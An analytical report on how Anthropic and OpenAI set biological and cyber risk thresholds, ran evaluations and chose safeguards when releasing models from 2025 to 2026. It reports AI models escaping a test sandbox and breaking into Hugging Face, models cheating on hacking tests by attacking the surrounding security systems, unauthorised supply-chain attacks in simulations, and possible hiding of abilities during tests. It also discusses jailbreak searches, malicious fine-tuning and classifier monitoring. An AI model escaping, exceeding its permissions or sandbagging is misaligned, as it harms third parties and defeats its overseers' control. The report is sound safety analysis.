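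The test also has to be able to detect success. Evaluators can check this by including a few people who already have the skill. If trained scientists also fail, the equipment may be faulty or the time too short, and the novices' failures mean little. If the scientists succeed, the developer has better reason to think the novices failed for lack of ability.

Finally, the result has to be precise enough for the threshold. In the laboratory trial, four successes among 77 people with access to models are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. A developer with a 20% threshold could have argued from this that mid-2025 models fell below it for novices with two months in a well-equipped laboratory. With a 10% threshold, the developer would have had to test more people or treat the threshold as crossed.

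## Biological weapons: how developers' threat models affected releases

The laboratory trial that could have ruled out a 20% success rate for novices ended only in August 2025, so Anthropic and OpenAI had to make their main release decisions that summer with cheaper and less realistic evidence. Those decisions and later ones are easier to compare if we ask which attacker the developer had in mind, what it compared the model with, what the threshold was, what result would have changed the decision, and what the developer did. The question of what result would have changed the decision is usually the hardest to answer from what developers publish.

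### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says a model crosses the ASL-3 threshold if it gives attackers with basic scientific or technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help in making, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic kept the rest of the threat model secret to avoid encouraging misuse, but said that the routes to such a weapon require a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently include at least one bottleneck step.

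Anthropic ran what it called a bioweapons acquisition uplift trial, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. On average, the plans scored 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, and 63% with Opus 4. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) gives the ratio of the Opus 4 score to the internet-only score as 2.53.

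Anthropic had concluded from a rough threat model that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

That caution was reasonable because each group had only about ten people. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9. But the caution also means Anthropic did not treat 2.8 as a firm limit, and nobody could have known beforehand how far below it a model had to score.

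The trial could not have reached the upper limit, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25%. Even if everyone using Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4. A ratio of 5 was possible only if the control group scored 20% or less. The trial therefore could not have refuted a claim that Opus 4 was not clearly dangerous, however much the model helped. The trial also scored only plans, and a score of 63% does not mean a plan has a 63% chance of working.

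Anthropic's other evidence was that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on several weapons-related tasks, and that some outside testers reported it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Outsiders could not easily check such results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. They found all three reports weak on example test questions and elicitation details, which a critic would need to repeat a test.

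No plausible test result would have changed the safeguards on Opus 4 at launch. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, because it wanted practice using them before they became essential. The tests did affect Sonnet 4, which had improved less and which Anthropic released under the older ASL-2 safeguards. Further testing could also have affected Opus 4 after launch, because Anthropic said it might switch off the new safeguards if the results showed that the model didn't need them.

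Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company's policy at the time also required the stronger safeguards until it had ruled out that the model had reached the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the available tests showed that the danger was plausible but could not show much more. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI thought only harder tests would reduce the uncertainty much.

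Anthropic's threat model affected the design of the safeguards more than the decision to use them. Its experts expected attackers to need the model's help repeatedly over a long period, so Anthropic concentrated on *universal jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that reliably get past all its protections, rather than on keeping every fact from users. The main safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that check conversations and block harmful parts of them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, monitored conversations afterwards, and exempted some vetted organisations from the blocking. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

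### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision with less explanation. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse websites, run code and do multi-step research. OpenAI announced in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry and activate the safeguards for that level. It called the decision precautionary, saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, which was its threshold for High.

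The attacker was a novice, and the baseline under OpenAI's framework was the tools available in 2021. OpenAI did not say what result would have led it to treat the agent as below High. It had planned laboratory studies of novices, but *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explained that OpenAI was already putting safeguards in place while it invested in that research.

The agent belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April. The browser and other tools may have made the agent more dangerous, or OpenAI may have become more cautious about a similar level of ability. OpenAI's statement fits both explanations, so an outsider couldn't use it to predict how OpenAI would classify the next model.

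A critic who thought the agent was harmless would also have had no claim to refute, because OpenAI never said that it was dangerous. The critic could only argue that the safeguards were more burdensome than the possible harm justified. That would have been difficult to show, since blocking some biology questions is a modest burden and a developer can stop doing it if the precaution turns out to be unnecessary.

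### gpt-oss

OpenAI could not rely on such safeguards for gpt-oss, two open-weight models it released on 5 August 2025. It had to make a claim about what the models could do, including after an attacker modified them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The company also asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

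To answer the first question, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score. They also let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges.

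The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI considered below High in both fields. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High. The researchers also ran the same biology tests on other open-weight models. On most tests, at least one of these models scored about as well as gpt-oss or better. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. They say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

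This threat model was unusually easy to test. The attacker was someone able to retrain the model, and OpenAI simulated the attack with its own staff and training software, which were probably better than an attacker's. A negative result from such strong testers is better evidence of safety than one from ordinary users. If the retrained model had reached High, OpenAI's framework would have required safeguards that nobody can reliably attach to published weights, so the company would have had to delay the release, change the model or break its own policy.

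The second question was less precise, because OpenAI did not say how large an advance would count as significant. "Most evaluations" also implies that gpt-oss was ahead of every other open-weight model on some of them.

The answer to the first question depended partly on whether OpenAI had judged o3 correctly. If o3 was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, a model could do worse than o3 and still be dangerous. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had been unwilling to treat ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 with more tools, as below High. The retrained gpt-oss could also browse the web, so comparing it with the agent would be a stricter test than comparing it with o3.

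The researchers also had only the training methods available in 2025, so OpenAI's conclusion will no longer hold if someone later finds a way to make gpt-oss much more capable.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the threshold for novel weapons

By early 2026, Anthropic's harder decisions concerned expert attackers. Its next threshold covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it judged the model to be below this threshold but warned that clearly ruling out this level of capability might soon be "difficult or impossible" with current methods.

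The policy then in force required Anthropic to withhold any model it couldn't show to be below the threshold, unless it could provide protections stricter than ASL-3, and it had not finished defining those. An inconclusive result would therefore have been enough to change the decision, and Anthropic expected to get one soon.

Later that month, Anthropic replaced both the threshold and the response. Under its new policy, a model that crosses the threshold for novel weapons needs protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and those protections must cover a wider range of uses. Anthropic also promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. The new standard is much easier to meet than the old one, and it does not by itself stop a release.

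Anthropic's May 2026 wording, about replacing a rare specialist, answers the first three questions well. It even gives an example of the team, a programme with millions of dollars and staff who recently earned PhDs from leading universities. But Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording considers only the replacement of scarce experts and excludes other ways a model could help. A model that let a team with its own specialist finish in one year instead of five might not count under it.

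In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. It treated the model as having crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons (CB-1) but judged it to be below the threshold for novel weapons (CB-2). Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic's June finding sounds close to the wording it had dropped in May, about whether a model could "significantly help" capable teams, although Anthropic did not say how damaging the weapons would be. The burden of proof had also changed. Under the rule that applied to Opus 4, such an unclear judgement would probably have counted as failing to rule out the threshold. In June, Anthropic relied instead on its best estimate that the model was below the threshold.

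Anthropic was more cautious than its rating required. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version, blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic explained that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Because these safeguards were already so broad, a finding that the model had crossed the CB-2 threshold would have changed little for ordinary customers. It could have mattered more for the vetted organisations that used Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions.

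### The August risk report and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, rated the risks from non-novel and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons, according to a summary on the investment platform Webull. The rating for non-novel weapons had worsened since February, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, because of a safeguard failure.

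Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025, the month Opus 4 was released, to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap probably added less risk than the number of conversations suggests. It still contradicted the claim that Anthropic's strongest models always had these safeguards. More tests of how hard the classifiers were to fool wouldn't have revealed that they were off. A developer also has to check that they are running wherever people use the model.

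Anthropic continued to judge its newer models below the threshold for novel weapons, though for Mythos 5.1 it did so "with some uncertainty". It released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as before. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for this judgement and noted that it depended on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. If the automated tests fall behind and the human ones take too long to repeat, a developer may have to judge a new model largely by results from an older one.

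In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. As with earlier versions, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biological safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

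Anthropic no longer specifies its tests in advance, so it is unclear what result would have changed the verdict. Experts can dispute a verdict using the definition of the threshold, but they can't point to a score that Anthropic had promised to treat as decisive.

### The High and Critical tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, Sol, on 17 November 2026, and rated both as High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biological tests for High from those for Critical, the next level up. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat, or if it completes the whole process of engineering a dangerous agent without human help.

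Separating the tests is useful because they can lead to different decisions. OpenAI had treated its main models as High since ChatGPT agent, so another high score on the tests for that level would only confirm the need for the safeguards already in use. A low score would matter only if OpenAI were willing to remove them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores on the High tests fell slightly from earlier results, and OpenAI did not lower its rating. A small fall was a poor reason to lower it, because models may hide their abilities.

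Scores on the Critical tests rose slightly. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, partly because the models might have recognized the tests. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. But a Critical rating in biology would have changed less than usual for GPT-6.2, because OpenAI had already rated it Critical in cybersecurity and strengthened its security.

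OpenAI also tried several exploratory tests, which Turner (2026) quotes at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, the model predicted the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it had to invent prediction methods for computational biology, and OpenAI scored the methods' accuracy and novelty separately. Both abilities could help a weapons programme, but they would help a hospital laboratory just as much, so a good score would be weak evidence of a threat without an argument connecting the two.

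A third test is closer to the second definition of Critical. Sequitur Research, an outside organisation, had Astra carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiments, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes, with no further guidance once a run had started. The simulated laboratory was well equipped, so the test did not cover an attacker with poor facilities. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet have a threshold for a concerning result. It cannot base a decision on any score until it sets one, but the results may help it choose a threshold for the next model.

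OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to draw ideas for new biological threats out of a version of Astra without safeguards. The experts reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for ideas. The result is therefore some evidence about that kind of attacker, but much weaker evidence about the expert in OpenAI's definition of Critical, who could suggest promising ideas to the model and correct its mistakes.

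### The answers compared

| Release | Attacker | Baseline | Threshold | Result that would have changed the decision | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | People with a basic science background | Internet only | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction | None at launch; a later rule-out could have removed the safeguards | Released it with ASL-3 safeguards |
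| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Novices | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful help in creating severe biological harm | Not stated | Released it with the safeguards for High |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | People able to retrain the model | o3 and other open-weight models | High capability, or a significant advance on open-weight models | High capability after malicious fine-tuning | Published the weights |
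| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | State programmes with moderate resources | None in the threshold's wording | Substantial help in developing weapons | Failure to rule the threshold out | Released it with ASL-3 safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Well-funded teams with recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Replacing a rare specialist | A judgement that it had crossed the threshold, with no score fixed in advance | Released Fable to everyone with safeguards, and Mythos to vetted organisations |
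| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Novices for High; experts, or the model alone, for Critical | Tools available in 2021, for High | High and Critical | Reaching Critical | Released it with safeguards, as High |

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the clearest case in which a test of biological ability could have stopped a release. In most other cases, the developer had safeguards ready and could release the model even if it would have been dangerous without them.

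### What "cannot rule out" does to falsifiability

A developer that adds safeguards unless it can rule out a danger will often add them to harmless models. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate for novices, and novices using the model actually succeed 5% of the time. In a trial with 80 novices, the developer could rule out 10% at 95% confidence only if three or fewer succeeded, so it would have about a 43% chance of clearing the model. With 160 novices, that chance would rise to 72%. In either trial, the developer would clear a model exactly at the threshold less than 5% of the time.

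This imbalance is deliberate, and it makes sense when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm. It also gives developers who find the safeguards burdensome a reason to pay for larger and better trials. If developers only had to respond to proof of danger, they could save money by running small trials, which rarely prove anything.

The claim "we cannot rule out serious uplift" is hard to falsify because it describes the state of the evidence rather than the model. Failing to find uplift doesn't contradict it. Only a test good enough to show that the model is below the threshold would, and newer models may replace the tested one before such a test is finished, as happened during the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

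Safeguards then become the default, and tests of a model's abilities lose their influence on the release decision. Anthropic originally said it might switch off the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4 if they proved unnecessary. Its current policy is to maintain or improve those protections for models that can help with non-novel weapons. Testing whether a model meets that lower threshold can no longer change much unless the result leads Anthropic to remove the protections.

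Developers now need to test the claim that attackers cannot get past their safeguards. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists, among the evidence about the company's safeguards, a section on whether effective universal jailbreaks are available and how quickly the company can fix them. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI likewise describes severe harm as a chain of steps, with safeguards intended to stop an attacker who has already completed one of them.

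In some ways, claims about safeguards are easier to refute than claims about ability. Looking for a jailbreak doesn't require a laboratory or a group of novices, and one success is hard to explain away. Anthropic defines the most worrying kind of jailbreak as one that extracts detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain, which a tester can check with a list of questions. The results can also change what the developer does before release. For example, SecureBio, an outside evaluator, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version of the model rarely refused certain dangerous requests when its classifiers were off, and that OpenAI supplied a version that did refuse them.

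Like any negative result, a failure to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That figure measures effort, and to judge the result an outsider would also need to know how many jailbreaks the searches found and whether the rate was falling. Human testing has a similar limit. If 100 skilled people each spend a week on a model and none finds a universal jailbreak, this rules out, at 95% confidence, a success rate above about 3% per person. At that rate, about 30 of 1,000 equally skilled attackers could still succeed within a week.

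Developers also expect to repair some failures, which makes their claim harder to define. Anthropic's outside testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before the release of Opus 4. The company fixed them and aimed to respond to new ones within days or weeks. Its claim was therefore that no jailbreak would last long enough to give an attacker serious help, so finding one jailbreak would not refute it.

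That claim still depends on the original threat model. A jailbreak that lasts two weeks may do little damage if an attacker needs the model's help for six months, but Anthropic's response will come too late if he needs only an afternoon. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it was uncertain how long attackers need access and was still studying the question. A developer could make the claim testable by stating how long that is, the longest time a jailbreak has kept working, and the point at which it would withdraw the model instead of repairing the safeguards again.

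Safeguards don't offer the same protection for open-weight models, because attackers can remove them. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because it concluded that even a retrained version was below its High capability threshold. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a later open-weight model reaches High, the standard it used for ChatGPT agent would mean keeping the weights private.

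## Cyberattacks: how developers' threat models affected releases

Tests of hacking can come much closer to the harm in a threat model than tests of biological attacks can, because evaluators can let a model break into a copy of a real web browser but cannot let it carry out a biological attack. By 2026, hacking tests left little doubt that the best models could attack software on their own. Developers still had to decide how much of this ability was too much and who should have access to it.

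### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating both the search for useful flaws and the writing of *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break in.

The Critical threshold is mainly about *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model is Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal.

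Neither threshold states a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, but for cybersecurity that date appears only in OpenAI's general criteria for choosing which risks to track.

Evaluators can test for Critical capability without a baseline because they only have to observe what the model does alone, though they would still need one to estimate how much harm a release would add. The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem for the High threshold. Once criminals have automated their attacks with other models, the "existing bottlenecks" are gone, and a new model with the same ability would arguably fall below the threshold because there would be no bottlenecks left for it to remove.

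OpenAI also doesn't define how many systems count as "many" or what makes a target "reasonably hardened", and neither threshold describes an attacker.

The required responses are clearer. OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses one widely inside the company. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what adequate safeguards and security would be. Crossing the Critical threshold should therefore affect the company well before release.

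### Two decisions in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any written commitment about cyberattacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 2.2 of its policy mentioned models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks, but Anthropic had not decided on a threshold or safeguards for them. Version 3.0 dropped the cyber category.

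OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month. It rated the model High in cybersecurity and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. The rating probably changed little, because OpenAI had been treating models as High since February and already had safeguards for them. Only a Critical rating would have required a halt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The model starts without any passwords and has to take over a company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt and reported these results:

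| Model | When AISI reported the result | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |

The usual comparison, two completions for GPT-5.5 against six for Mythos Preview, therefore uses a later version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic also gave the newer version to its partners. The GPT-5.5 figure is uncertain too, since Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports three of ten in the May results.

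Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence. If both had the same chance of success, a gap as large as two successes against six would appear in about one comparison in six. Testers would need about 23 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 60%. To distinguish 20% from 30%, they would need almost 300 with each.

The simulated network was also an easy target, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the model meets the Critical threshold, which concerns well-protected systems.

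The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, but that anyone could use GPT-5.5. The two companies made different release decisions about models with similar results, and the company with a written threshold made the less restrictive one.

#### What Mythos Preview added

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a wider range of evidence. It combined scores from several cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Part of the confusion about Mythos arose because an early internal version was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

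Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them in practice. Both attackers and defenders start by finding a flaw, but mainly attackers need to exploit it. So a model that improved only at exploiting flaws would be a stronger candidate for restriction than one that improved equally at finding and exploiting them.

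The review supports Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was unusual, but it doesn't show that a model seven months ahead of the trend is too dangerous to release. Showing that would require an estimate of how many more companies criminals could break into with it. If other developers stay on the trend, their models will reach the same level in about seven months, and restricting Mythos Preview will then achieve little unless they restrict theirs too.

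#### The general release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. The release announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, it also had no written condition for ending the restriction. Anthropic may have thought that the new safeguards were good enough, that defenders had enough time to prepare, or that GPT-5.5 had made the restriction less useful. An outsider would check the first reason by looking at attempts to get around the safeguards, the second by counting the flaws defenders had fixed, and the third by comparing the two companies' models. An outsider who doesn't know which reason was decisive can't tell what evidence would have kept Fable 5 restricted.

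### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Critical threshold became relevant that August, shortly after a serious accident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that during a hacking test in July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not involved.

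OpenAI's actions over the following weeks had two causes, and only one of them was the threshold:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | The threshold |
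| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned training run was still on hold | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted that run | It had put new safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with limits on advanced hacking | It judged the safeguards sufficient |

#### August: "cannot rule out"

OpenAI announced the August finding the day after reaching it, before it had finished testing Astra. It strengthened protection of the model's weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

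The threshold delayed work and increased the computing power it required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported eleven days later that a significant number of Astra training runs and tests were still paused. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. If the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

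However, OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, and work that met the new requirements continued. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and that by writing the requirements it was specifying the safeguards, as the framework demanded. But it was writing them when it already had the model and wanted to continue, and a developer in that position can choose a standard it knows it can meet. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to update the document before any of its models reached this level, but on 18 August it was still promising to do so.

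It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI would have done without the threshold. The Hugging Face incident had already exposed weak isolation and gaps in monitoring. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated it. The incident led OpenAI to monitor tool use in the training and testing of all its strongest models, and the August finding led it to extend this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

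Three days after the finding, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release Astra. The timing and safeguards remained open questions.

#### 1 September: the evidence for Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its evidence shows how quickly hacking benchmarks can stop being useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. But it may have seen some of those flaws in training, and in one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

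The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model broke out of a web browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to that version. In a separate test, it gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

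These tests fit the Critical threshold much better than AISI's simulated network does, because the targets were real and protected and the flaws were new. But the threshold requires "many" targets, and these tests covered only two, a browser and an operating system.

Tests by an outside company, Irregular, gave less clear results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the successful attacks used zero-days in browsers and mobile phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven of the most difficult challenges. Seven failures are weak evidence that Astra can't solve challenges this difficult, since at best they rule out success rates above about 35%.

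A critic could use Irregular's results to argue that Astra was not Critical, and OpenAI could cite the browser and the operating system as evidence that it was. Neither side would be clearly wrong, because the threshold doesn't specify how many systems a model must defeat or how well protected they must be. OpenAI cautiously chose the stricter rating, but that choice had become easier by then, because most of the new safeguards were in place and the release was two days away.

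#### 3 September: release with limits

OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning. Its threat model for misuse included three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI considered both well-resourced attackers and smaller groups. It also considered harm that Astra might cause without a malicious user, as in the Hugging Face incident.

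The public version refuses most advanced hacking requests. Vetted defenders can apply for a more permissive version called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI opened to a small group first. The difference between the two is large:

| Task | Astra with standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to show that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulating an attacker to test a company's defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

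Two claims now carry most of the weight: that ordinary users cannot get around the refusals, and that attackers cannot pass the vetting.

OpenAI published a good deal of evidence for the first claim. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test left out the classifiers and monitors that also protect the public version. Without them, a 91.5% refusal rate would not be reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying. Four outside companies tested the combined safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it took steps to block them.

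There is much less public evidence for the second claim. OpenAI requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security, and it recognises that attackers may take over a trusted account. It did not publish how many impostors its checks would catch. An impostor who passed the checks would have access to a model that writes most of the exploits they request.

A failure of the safeguards could have prevented Astra's release. A higher hacking score would not have, because OpenAI had already given the model its highest rating, Critical, and the framework allows the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards. The framework requires OpenAI to set a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the public summary of its safeguards report gives test scores and no minimum passing scores. OpenAI may have set these minimums internally, but outsiders can only see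 that the company's leaders judged the results good enough.

The rating affected how OpenAI released Astra. Later in September, OpenAI released two smaller models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It classed both as High and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models, not the stronger set it had built for Astra. The Critical threshold therefore determined which models needed extra protection, but it did not prevent any of their releases.

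More evidence about the model's own behaviour emerged after release. OpenAI had given models difficult or impossible hacking tasks in which they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's result was correct for its own tests, but AISI's shows that the improvement did not extend to every situation.

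### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave some defenders an advantage over the public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how long such an advantage should last.

They start from the premise that defenders have more to do than attackers. A defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for people to install it, while an attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The attacker can also study the released patch to work out what the flaw was.

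The model is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond to it. The AI company moves first, choosing how many weeks defenders will have the new AI model before attackers get it, or withholding it from both. A defender and an attacker then compete over one or more flaws for up to 48 weeks. Each week, each side attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it has.

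The researchers estimated these probabilities for five AI models, including:

| Step | With Claude Opus 4.6 | With Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 29% | 37% |

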